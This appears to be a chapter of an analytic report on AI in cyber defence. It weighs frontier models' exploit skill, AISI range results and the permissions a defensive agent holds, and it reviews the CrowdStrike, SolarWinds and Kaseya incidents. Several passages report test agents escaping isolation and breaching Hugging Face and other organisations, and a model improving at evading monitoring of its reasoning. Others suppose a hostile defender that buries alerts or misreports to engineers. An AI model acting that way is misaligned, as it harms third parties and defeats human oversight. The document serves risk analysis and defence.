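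The shared picture of the world doesn't show that either, although it suggests that a good defender could learn to attack fairly easily. Even contests arise mainly in live defence, for example when the hospital's defender and an intruder both try to control the same administrator account.

The thesis also concerns the extreme task of holding off an existential threat from misaligned AI indefinitely, and a hospital needs much less protection than that. The thesis looks even weaker outside software, because someone can protect a city from a pandemic with air filters and protective clothing without any of the skill needed to start one.

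### Claude Mythos Preview

In early 2026, defensive and offensive skills seemed separate. Anthropic wrote in March that its Opus 4.6 model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. That difference largely disappeared with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, compared the models on about 1,000 open-source projects. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash it could cause on a five-level scale. Level 1 is a basic crash, and level 5 is complete control over what the program does next.

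| Severity of the worst crash | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | about 250–275 | 595 |
| Levels 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Level 5 | 0 | 10 |

The less serious crashes roughly doubled, and complete takeovers rose from none to ten, all in fully patched programs. In another test, the models tried to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, although the test left out the sandbox that normally confines the browser.

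According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to attack systems. They attribute its attack skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and they think the same improvements made it better at patching. Outsiders can't easily check this account, and a model that learns programming from large amounts of code probably also learns a good deal about security. But if the account is roughly right, a developer who only wants a model to get better at patching may also make it better at attacking.

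Opus 4.6 is evidence against a strict reading of the symmetry thesis, because it found serious flaws in well-tested software but could barely exploit them. However, the gap between finding and exploiting flaws closed within months, apparently without anyone trying to close it.

Attack skill also made Mythos Preview a better defender. It found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system that runs many servers. From reading the code alone, the researchers might have concluded that nobody could exploit the flaw, because a standard protection normally stops that kind of attack. The model's working exploit showed that the protection did not cover this code and that anyone on the internet could take over an affected server. A defender unable to write exploits could have given the flaw the lowest priority.

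### Finding flaws and exploiting them

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, assesses the two skills separately. It combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing. On the combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Only one benchmark, which asks models to write detection rules, explicitly concerns defence.

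Its evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. However, Anthropic was offering selected organisations up to $100 million in credits to search their software, so they may have found more flaws because they looked harder. The startup AISLE claimed that even some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms.

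Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantage in this area is probably mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. It attributes the reduction in false alarms partly to the model's skill at writing exploits, which lets it test whether a suspected flaw is real.

A hospital could therefore use an older model that finds flaws well but exploits them badly. It would have to run the model for longer and pay engineers to sort through more false alarms, but the model could do less damage on its own. This works only as long as attackers don't have a tool that finds flaws much better.

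### Newer models and whole networks

An exploit for one program is only part of breaking into an organisation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can do the rest on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks they try to take over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May, a newer version completed the range in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

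The Last Ones was an easy target, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. By December, AISI had a much harder range, which *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes as a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The models had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password from the research department's systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

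Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a GPT-6.2 Astra run cost a median of $168 and took 15.4 hours. It also lists reasons for caution: AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security staff were watching the network, and a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach internal systems earlier than intended. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, but he thought the newest models could perhaps compromise some British company networks on their own.

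OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, Critical, in September. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

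*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, reports more mixed results. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest group. On a separate set of tasks about evading detection, the score rose only from 51% to 52%. Attack skills evidently don't all improve together, so a model might become good at breaking into systems while remaining fairly easy to catch, which would help anyone who had to supervise it.

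The newer results make it harder to rely on an older model for defence. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that openly available models lag the best ones by four to six months, and he expects attackers to be able to download something comparable to Astra during 2027. They could then search much better than the hospital could with the model it had chosen for that model's limited abilities.

### Defence that needs little attack skill

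The symmetry thesis has an exception for general countermeasures, which block whole categories of attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* lists several that Haigh recommended after the Zero Energy result. Organisations should disconnect systems that don't need the internet, take old equipment offline if nobody can patch or monitor it, keep tested backups, and use passkeys, which are login keys that a fake website can't steal. The hospital's staff could do all of this without knowing how to write an exploit.

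Memory-safe languages prevent a large share of the flaws in some kinds of software. Google has reported that memory errors made up 76% of the vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and 24% in 2024, after its developers began writing much of their new code in such languages. These languages don't prevent logic flaws, where a program runs as written but the code allows something it shouldn't. Carlini and colleagues found many logic flaws with Mythos Preview, including ways to log in without a password and for strangers to make themselves administrators.

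Programs written in memory-safe languages can still contain memory flaws. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one such program, which isolates the customers of a shared computer from one another. The developers had switched off the language's protection in part of the program because that part had to communicate directly with the hardware. The flaw there would let one customer's software write into the host computer's memory, although the model couldn't turn this into a working exploit.

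Some protections also hold up better than others against AI attackers. Carlini and colleagues distinguish protections that make an attack impossible without a further flaw from those that only make it tedious. They expect the tedious kind to become much weaker, because an AI can work through tedious steps quickly and cheaply. Strong barriers can still stop an AI. Mythos Preview found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an outsider could trigger remotely, but other protections kept it from exploiting any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans. It did take control when it started with an ordinary user's account.

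Correctly separated networks can provide such a barrier. The hospital could put an old scanning machine on a network that only the imaging server can reach. Doctors still need the images, so some connection must remain, and one wrong setting could open others. Zero Energy had separate corporate, management and research networks, yet its designers overlooked a mistake in the router. Finding such a mistake before an intruder does requires looking for a way across the barrier, which takes some of an attacker's skill.

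These measures also take very different amounts of time. The hospital could disconnect an unneeded service in an afternoon, as OpenSSH's developers did when they closed off unused code, and it could probably give its staff passkeys within months. Rewriting its patient records system might take years. Android's improvement took even Google five years, and came mainly from writing new code safely while old code remained in use. Mathematical proofs are slower still without AI help, judging by the 20 person-years spent on seL4.

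AI could speed up the slow measures, and Carlini and colleagues recommend using it to help replace old systems. But an AI that can reliably rewrite a million lines of code on its own has to be good at coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's attack skill to general improvements in these abilities. The AI that built the hospital's new system might therefore be highly skilled at attack, even though the system itself would need no such skill to protect the hospital.

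General countermeasures also leave important work undone. The hospital would still need to notice an intruder who had stolen a nurse's passkey, decide which computers to isolate, and repair logic flaws that no programming language rules out. But these countermeasures can reduce the amount of work that requires an attacker's skills, particularly if the hospital starts putting them in place before an attack.

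### Attempts to remove or restrict attack skill

If defenders need capable models, developers might try to keep the defensive skills and remove the offensive ones. Mythos Preview suggests that leaving exploit writing out of the training goals isn't enough. Developers could also remove exploit code from the training data, or train the finished model to perform badly at attacks. The FreeBSD case suggests that this would make the model worse at deciding which flaws matter. A model that still understood programs deeply might also work out much of what the developers had removed.

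Refusal training leaves the skill in place and teaches the model not to use it for certain requests. When OpenAI tested its models with prompts designed to get around this training, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who tried eight times would have about an even chance of success. OpenAI also uses other systems to scan for misuse, and the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that look risky. However, the GPT-6.2 models at first resisted prompts designed to evade refusals less well, according to the system card Mowshowitz quotes, and OpenAI had to adjust what they would refuse.

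Companies have also restricted who can use these skills. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. It offered the model through Project Glasswing to large technology, security and financial organisations, the Linux Foundation, and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. The aim was to let them secure important software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI likewise gave a small group of testers first access to Astra's advanced cyber functions, and planned to extend access to other defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. The public version of GPT-6.2 Astra requires separate verification for cyber work, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*.

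These measures mainly limit misuse by customers. Project Glasswing can keep a criminal from using Mythos Preview, but it doesn't change what the model would do on a bank's network if it were misaligned. The project could even increase the possible harm, because the organisations that qualify for access are often the ones whose systems matter most. A hospital that passed the checks would get a model that is better at defending its network but also better at attacking it. Refusals have a similar limit, because a model that won't help a stranger break into a hospital might still break into one in pursuit of its own goals, and only its alignment would stop it.

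OpenAI accordingly treats malicious users and the model's own unauthorised actions as separate dangers. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after agents took unauthorised actions against real people. OpenAI guards against such actions with alignment training and with monitors that read the model's reasoning, check its actions and can stop a task. It says these monitors cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is already better than GPT-6 Astra at evading the monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

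### When missing skill can stand in for alignment

The hospital's choice between an old scanner and a new one shows what a lack of attack skill is worth. The figures are illustrative and leave out M. The old scanner finds fewer flaws and brings a gain of $600,000. It can't exploit flaws, but if it were hostile it could still hide one. Suppose an outsider then had a 1% chance of finding the hidden flaw and doing $300 million of damage. H would be $3 million, so the hospital could accept up to a 1 in 5 chance that the scanner is working against it.

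The hospital gains $900,000 from the new scanner, but the scanner could do the $300 million of damage itself, so the hospital could accept at most about a 1 in 333 chance that it would. The old scanner lacks the skill to do that damage, so the hospital needs much less evidence that it is aligned.

This advantage shrinks as attackers improve. If better tools gave outsiders a 20% chance of finding the hidden flaw, H for the old scanner would rise to $60 million and the limit would fall to 1 in 100. A failure of omission would be far more dangerous, even though the scanner had gained no new abilities. The old scanner would probably also be less useful by then, because attackers would find more of the flaws it missed by mistake.

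For some jobs the hospital doesn't have this choice. A system that tests the network by breaking into it, or that works out which flaws an attacker could exploit, has to be good at attacking. A system too unskilled to be dangerous would also be useless for the job. The hospital would have to rely on evidence that the system is aligned, or restrict its access so that it has little opportunity to misuse its skills.

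## The access and knowledge that protective work requires

Restricting access is fairly easy when an AI only searches code for flaws, because it can work on a copy. An AI that responds to attacks on a live network needs privileged access, which is permission to read, change or stop systems that ordinary users and programs cannot access.

### One incident, step by step

Tarnbrook Diagnostics, an invented company, tests blood samples for several hospitals. An AI system defends its 2,000 computers. One Saturday night, an intruder uses a technician's stolen password and a flaw in a file-sharing program to start copying patients' results.

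The defender reads the logs and notices that the technician's account is downloading thousands of files. It disconnects the computers the intruder has reached and disables the account. It then installs a fix for the file-sharing program and restores two damaged databases from backups.

| Step | Permission | Knowledge | What the same permission allows if misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | Read records of logins, files and network traffic | What normal activity looks like, and which machines keep no records | Spying on staff and finding the places nobody watches |
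| Isolating machines | Disconnect any computer | Which machines the laboratory can do without | Stopping all testing, or cutting off the security team |
| Revoking accounts | Disable accounts and reset passwords | Who holds which powers, and which accounts are for emergencies | Locking out the administrators, or logging in as one of them |
| Installing a fix | Run new software on every machine | What the flaw is and which machines have it | Running any program anywhere, including one that deletes logs |
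| Restoring backups | Read and overwrite stored data | Where the copies are and which is the last clean one | Copying every patient's results, or destroying the means of recovery |

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, already suggests using AI for much of this work. Its *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) says AI may help piece together an incident from logs, work out the order of response actions on accounts, computers and networks, and start recovery procedures. It says a person should approve destructive or irreversible changes, such as restoring a system.

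The permission to install fixes is probably the most dangerous of the five, because a system that can run new software on every machine can do most of what the others allow. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives the example of an AI agent that installs patches and can write to any file. Someone outside the IT team asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall's logs, and it does both because its permissions allow it to. An honest mistake in installing a fix can also crash many machines at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did.

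### Starting inside the network

An outside attacker has to gain each of these permissions, and most attempts fail to get them all. GreyNoise saw the PaperCut attacker gain control of the wider network at about 3% of the organisations affected, and Claude Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in three of its first ten attempts. Tarnbrook's defender already has that kind of control, so it could copy the patients' results, lock out the administrators and wipe the backups without breaking into any machine.

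An AI that writes exploits in a sealed laboratory may be much better at attacking than Tarnbrook's defender, but it can reach only machines that the researchers are willing to lose. To harm Tarnbrook, it would have to get itself or its exploit out of the laboratory, and the exploit would then have to work.

Suppose losing its whole network would cost Tarnbrook $100 million, and a hostile defender would have a 90% chance of causing that loss. H is then $90 million. If the defender is worth $1 million to the company, Tarnbrook can accept at most a 1 in 90 chance that it is hostile.

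A leaked exploit could harm many companies. Suppose it had a 20% chance of doing the same damage at each of 100 companies like Tarnbrook, for an expected loss of $2 billion. If a hostile exploit writer had a 1% chance of leaking it, H would be $20 million. With the same $1 million gain, the researchers could accept a 1 in 20 chance that the system was hostile. That is more than four times the chance acceptable for the defensive job, so the defensive job would need the more trustworthy system.

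However, this depends on how well the laboratory prevents leaks. If the chance of a leak were 4.5%, the two jobs would have the same limit. At 10%, the exploit writer's limit would be 1 in 200, and offensive work would need more trust, as intuition usually suggests.

### Knowledge and control over what others see

Besides its permissions, a defensive AI gains knowledge of the company's weaknesses, since finding them is often its job. The Australian guide to cyber defence suggests using AI to search logs for actions an attacker could take without setting off an alert. In one of its scenarios, a model with fairly broad permissions looks for minor weaknesses that together allow a serious attack. It links a harmless-looking setting, an account with too many permissions and a small software flaw into a route across the network. Engineers need this information to close the gaps, but until they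 do, it could also guide an attack.

Tarnbrook's defender also has the details of the response plan, including who is on call on Saturday night, how long they usually take to answer, and which backups stay connected to the network. An intruder might spend weeks learning this, and could set off an alarm while trying.

The defender can also decide what other people see. In another scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an AI platform ranks alerts for a company's analysts, who come to trust it to suppress false alarms, which would also let it suppress a true one. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that companies face more than 3,000 security alerts a day and that many leave nearly half uninvestigated. A hostile defender at such a company could hide an alert without deleting it, by giving it a low priority and leaving it among the hundreds that nobody opens.

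A system that can only read logs and write summaries can still influence the engineers who have permission to disconnect machines. If it reports that Saturday night's downloads were a routine backup, they may not investigate. This influence is easy to overlook because the system needs so few permissions.

An attacker with all these advantages is an insider, a person or system that uses authorised access against those who granted it. Human security staff can also misuse their access, and companies grant it anyway. But one member of staff can usually watch only a few systems at a time, whereas Tarnbrook's defender can work on all 2,000 computers at once. The exploit writer in its sealed laboratory has no information about Tarnbrook's staff or backups, and nobody at Tarnbrook relies on its reports.

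### AI agents in security operations in 2026

Survey estimates of how many companies already have such defenders vary widely. In *Defenders Reluctant to Deploy Agentic AI as a Cybersecurity Tool*, Palmer (2026) reports research by the security company Flashpoint which found that only 25% of security teams had actively deployed AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* describes a poll of 534 security and IT leaders in which 74% said they had deployed AI agents, up from 36% in May. The startup Strike48 ran that poll, which covered only organisations with at least 200 employees and a security operations function.

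Security teams may also use AI tools without giving them much to do. In a survey for the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow (Crowley, 2026, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights*).

Most companies still keep a person in charge of the actions. In the Strike48 poll, 47% had people carry out actions or approve them beforehand, 23% let agents act within set boundaries, and 30% allowed high or full autonomy. In Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations*, a survey by another security vendor, 14% let AI take some remediation actions independently, 70% required human approval, and 13% let AI only make recommendations. Vendors have an interest in making their products look widely accepted, and respondents can interpret "high autonomy" differently. Even so, a substantial minority of companies probably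 already let AI act on live networks without prior approval.

Another SANS survey suggests that these companies have gone further than the evidence supports. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that 39% of practitioners used AI for automated incident response, although only 7% called their deployment fully autonomous. It also reports that 37% were confident in AI's incident response decisions without human involvement, but only 30% were confident that it could confirm a threat was real. Those answers are hard to reconcile, because a good response usually depends on knowing whether there is an attack.

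About two-thirds of respondents said that an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year. Only 25% tracked what share of real threats their AI caught. The rest would have trouble noticing if a sandbagging or careless AI defender failed to catch threats.

Official advice is more cautious than practice. The five countries' guidance advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. Taken literally, that would rule out most of what Tarnbrook's defender does, since disabling an administrator's account is neither low-risk nor non-sensitive. The Australian Signals Directorate's own guide is less strict. It allows AI to run several response procedures at machine speed, but to take actions without approval only if they are narrow, preapproved and reversible.

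### Agents that exceeded their scope

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the attack skills of two models in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), they ran code on 41 of its production machines, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July. OpenAI's technical report describes the models' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

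Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company* notes that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests because agents had taken unauthorised actions.

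These incidents happened during evaluations, and the systems involved were mostly not defending anything. OpenAI had asked its models to attack and had switched off some safeguards to test how capable the models were. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stressed that this did not reflect normal deployment, and OpenAI says its product guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe. Tarnbrook therefore can't use the incidents to estimate how often a deployed defender would exceed its instructions.

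They bear most directly on the sealed laboratory. OpenAI's test was supposed to run in something like a sealed laboratory, but the isolation failed. In the earlier example, the exploit writer needed less alignment than the live defender only while the chance of a leak stayed below 4.5%. The true chance can't be estimated from a few failures among an unknown number of tests, but anyone who relies on isolation now has to show that theirs is less likely to fail.

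According to OpenAI, the tested models broke into another company, Hugging Face, to finish a task, so an agent can do serious damage without wanting to harm its victim. Tarnbrook's defender might pursue an intruder into a hospital's network through the connection Tarnbrook uses to send test results. The defender might already have the permission it needed to do this, whereas the tested models had to get past controls to reach Hugging Face.

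The difference in safeguards may also be smaller than it looks, because AI companies relax some restrictions for verified defenders. A model used for defence could therefore behave more like the tested models than the public versions do, although it would still have the monitoring that OpenAI says the test lacked.

The Australian Signals Directorate expects AI agents to strengthen defence considerably, but wants organisations to begin with lower-risk uses and widen an agent's permissions only as they gain confidence in it.

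### Narrower access and slower responses

Tarnbrook doesn't have to give one system all five permissions all the time. Security engineers follow a rule called least privilege, under which each person or program gets only the access its task requires. One agent could read logs but change nothing. Another could disconnect office computers but not the machines that analyse blood. A third could install only patches that an engineer had approved, and a fourth could restore data from backups but not delete the backups.

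Joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends separate agents for separate functions, credentials that expire when the job is finished, and human approval for high-impact actions. It also recommends that agents be unable to write to logs or change their own permissions. The restriction on permissions matters particularly for an agent that manages accounts, which could otherwise give itself whatever access the company had withheld.

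Software has to enforce these limits, since an agent can ignore an instruction. In the Strike48 poll, 46% of respondents said they would require technical enforcement before trusting an agent to act alone. Many organisations are far from that standard. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organisations let AI agents act without human approval, but only 49% can audit everything the agents do.

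Narrower access can greatly reduce H. If separate agents and offline backups cut a hostile defender's chance of destroying Tarnbrook's network from 90% to 5%, H falls to $5 million and the acceptable chance of hostility rises from 1 in 90 to 1 in 5. This assumes that the agents would not cooperate, which is doubtful if they are copies of one model. Time limits on access also don't remove what the defender has learned. Tarnbrook can cancel a password, but the agent may keep its notes on the response plan unless someone erases them. If they are erased, the agent has to learn the network again before the next attack.

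Requiring human approval is the most burdensome limit because it takes time. If 5% of 3,000 daily alerts led to a proposed action and each approval took two minutes, approvals would take five hours a day. Fuchs cites a survey in which two-thirds of security teams already couldn't keep pace with their alerts.

The delay can also be expensive during an attack. Suppose malicious software scrambles the files on another 20 of Tarnbrook's computers every minute. A defender that can isolate machines by itself stops the attack in ten seconds, after losing three or four computers. If it has to wait 15 minutes for an engineer to wake up and approve, Tarnbrook loses 300. At $1,000 each, the wait costs about $300,000.

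Whether Tarnbrook should require human approval depends on how much it distrusts the defender. Suppose a hostile defender could do $5 million of harm a year if it could isolate any machine freely, and $500,000 if a person had to approve. With one fast attack every ten years, waiting for approval costs an average of $30,000 a year, so requiring it is worthwhile if the chance that the defender is hostile exceeds about 1 in 150. If fast attacks come every year, the threshold rises to 1 in 15. A company that put the chance at 1 in 50 would require approval in the first case but not in the second, even though it had no more reason to trust the system.

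The most urgent steps are often the easiest to reverse. Tarnbrook could let the defender isolate office computers and suspend ordinary accounts immediately, much as Ghanem proposes. Installing new software everywhere and overwriting databases require far more dangerous permissions, but they can usually wait 15 minutes. Even the PaperCut attacker needed almost four hours to reach a first victim. The hard cases are machines that urgently need disconnecting but whose loss would be harmful, such as a blood analyser that an intruder has reached while it is processing samples for an operation.

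Approval also protects Tarnbrook only if the engineer can tell whether the proposed action is sensible. At three in the morning, the engineer will probably read a summary that the defender wrote, based on alerts that the defender selected. A hostile system could falsely report that the administrators' accounts are compromised and get permission to disable them. To catch this, the engineer needs logs that the defender cannot alter and enough time to read them, so a 15-minute approval takes even longer.

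## When privileged security software fails or is subverted

Companies gave protective software this kind of access long before AI could run it. Antivirus programs, network monitors and remote-management tools read files, install updates and stop other programs on millions of machines. Their past failures give some idea of how much harm trusted security software can do and how quickly it can do it.

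The harm spreads partly because of the software's deep permissions and partly because of how it is deployed and updated. Tarnbrook runs the same version of its security software on all 2,000 computers, because one unprotected machine would give an intruder a way in. The maker sends out new detection rules every day, and they install automatically, because new attacks appear at that pace. Other security products may be set to ignore the software, since two programs that both look for suspicious behaviour can flag each other as threats. Each choice is sensible, but together they let one bad update reach every computer at once with little to stop it.

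### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike's security software, Falcon, watches computers for signs of attack. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. From there it can see every program start and block malicious ones, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). Windows loads this part early in start-up so it can catch malicious software that also starts early.

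New versions of CrowdStrike's program go through long testing, including certification by Microsoft. Detection rules reach customers separately and much faster, as data files that the program reads. On 19 July 2024, the company sent out a file with two new rules for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange messages.

The definition for this type of rule listed 21 fields, but Falcon supplied values for only 20. The mismatch had done no harm since February because every earlier rule had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard accepts anything, so Falcon never looked up the missing value. One of the new rules required a particular value there, so Falcon looked for a 21st entry in a list of 20, read whatever came next in memory, and treated it as the address of some text. The address was invalid. Windows closes an ordinary program that makes this mistake,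 but the whole machine stops if the mistake is in kernel code.

CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the error. Its developers had chosen 12 automated test cases for this type of rule, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. They had also run a stress test, using a rule that matched any value. A separate validator checked the new rules against the definition with 21 fields, so it found nothing wrong. The company had already sent customers several rules of the same type without trouble. These checks all missed the error because none of them compared the definition with what Falcon supplied. CrowdStrike also did not run each new rule in Falcon before release, or send it to a small group of customers first.

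The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but this did little to help machines that had already crashed. Each time a machine restarted, Falcon loaded early, read the same file and crashed the machine again, often before it could download a corrected version. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* describes the remedy as starting each machine in safe mode, which leaves out most added software, and deleting the file. Someone usually had to do this at the machine, and might also need a recovery key if the disk was encrypted. Ten days after the update, about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were back online.

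Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, or about 109,000 for each minute the file was available. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services. The insurance company Parametrix (2024) estimated that the outage directly cost America's 500 largest companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, of which healthcare companies lost $1.9 billion. The figure is rough because Parametrix published it within five days, and the company sells cover against such outages. The estimate leaves out smaller companies, public bodies and nearly everyone outside the United States.

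The CrowdStrike outage was an accident, and Falcon could have done much more damage. A harmful update to the program itself could have erased victims' disks. According to CrowdStrike, the flaw in this case could make Falcon read from the wrong part of memory, but it did not let anyone write to a location they chose. Most victims therefore lost time rather than data.

### SolarWinds and Kaseya

In 2020, Russia's foreign intelligence service used Orion, a trusted product from the Texas company SolarWinds for monitoring and managing networks, to reach SolarWinds' customers. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the attackers made the automated system that turns source code into the finished product add a backdoor to new versions of Orion, but left the stored source code unchanged. As with Thompson's compiler, someone could have read every line of the stored source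 and found nothing wrong.

Customers could download the infected updates from late March to early June 2020. GAO's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022) reports that the backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks to avoid detection, then collected information about the network and contacted the attackers, who decided whether to go further. A security company first found evidence of the campaign in November.

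SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an infected update, but that the attackers compromised fewer than 100. An American official said that nine federal agencies were among the victims. The larger number includes customers who downloaded the update but never installed it, and others who installed it on a server with no internet access, where the backdoor couldn't contact the attackers. Of the rest, the attackers seem to have pursued only a few. They mainly wanted intelligence, although the GAO notes that their access would have allowed far more destructive operations.

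In July 2021, an affiliate of the REvil criminal group exploited two flaws in Kaseya's VSA, a program that IT companies use to manage their clients' computers remotely. The affiliate sent those computers a false update that encrypted their files, then demanded payment to unlock them. The Dutch security volunteers at DIVD had already reported one of the flaws, according to DIVD's *Kaseya VSA Limited Disclosure* (2021), and were helping Kaseya check its patches when the attack came.

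Kaseya's *Anti-Virus and Firewall Exclusions and Trusted Apps* tells customers which folders and programs their antivirus software must ignore for VSA to work properly. Sophos' *Independence Day* (2021) explains that these exceptions let the false update arrive unscanned. Sophos, which sells antivirus software, adds that some products still detected the encryption program itself despite the exceptions.

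Kaseya (2021) reported that attackers had breached about 50 of its direct customers and, through them, between 800 and 1,500 small businesses.

| Group | Number with the product | Number compromised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations that downloaded infected Orion updates | nearly 18,000 | fewer than 100 | under 0.6% |
| Kaseya's direct customers | more than 35,000 | about 50 | about 0.1% |
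| Small businesses those customers manage | 800,000–1,000,000 | 800–1,500 | about 0.1–0.2% |

Kaseya published its figures three days after the attack and had an interest in keeping them low. Its totals also include customers this attack probably couldn't reach. *Kaseya Ransomware Attack*, guidance from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, cites Kaseya as finding no evidence that attackers had compromised anyone using the version Kaseya hosted. Kaseya still shut that version down within an hour of the first warnings.

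Estimates of H for an AI defender should start from the larger numbers. The SolarWinds attackers seriously breached fewer than 100 customers, largely because spies prefer to stay hidden, and a misaligned system might have no such reason to hold back. Orion customers without internet access were safe because the backdoor depended on outside instructions. An AI defender that could plan for itself wouldn't need such instructions, so disconnecting the network from the internet would not protect Tarnbrook.

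### Protective relays and the 2003 blackout

Defensive systems can also spread harm without any update or attacker. Power grids depend on protective relays, devices that monitor the voltage and current on a line and disconnect it if they detect a short circuit. Without them, a fallen tree could destroy expensive equipment. But disconnecting a line does not reduce the demand for electricity, so neighbouring lines have to carry more. If a relay disconnects a healthy line by mistake, it may overload the next one.

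Some relays have defects that cause such mistakes only when the grid is already in trouble. Engineers call these defects hidden failures because a relay can work properly for years before a disturbance exposes one.

On 14 August 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) traced the start to Ohio. At 14:14, the alarm software in the control room of FirstEnergy, a local power company, stopped working. The operators didn't realise this for more than an hour, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. Meanwhile, three major lines sagged into trees that FirstEnergy had failed to trim, and relays correctly disconnected them. At 16:05:57, a relay disconnected a fourth line, Sammis–Star, although nothing had touched it.

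The relay on that line tested for short circuits by dividing voltage by current. Suppose a healthy line carries 1,000 amps at 200,000 volts, which gives 200 ohms, and the relay disconnects the line if the result falls below 100. A short circuit lowers the voltage and sharply raises the current, so the result drops to a few ohms. But if neighbouring lines fail, and the line's current doubles while its voltage sags to 180,000, the result is 90 ohms. The relay then disconnects the line even though it has no short circuit and the grid is relying on it more than usual.

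The relay on the Sammis–Star line was a backup, which engineers had set to respond to distant faults in case a neighbouring relay failed. Similar relays then disconnected one overloaded line after another across Ohio and Michigan. The task force concluded that these relays had greatly expanded and accelerated the blackout, though they had not caused it. Without them, some of the lines might have held for another 20 or 30 minutes, perhaps long enough for operators to save the rest of the grid by cutting off part of Ohio. Instead, the collapse took about seven minutes and shut down more than 500 generating units.

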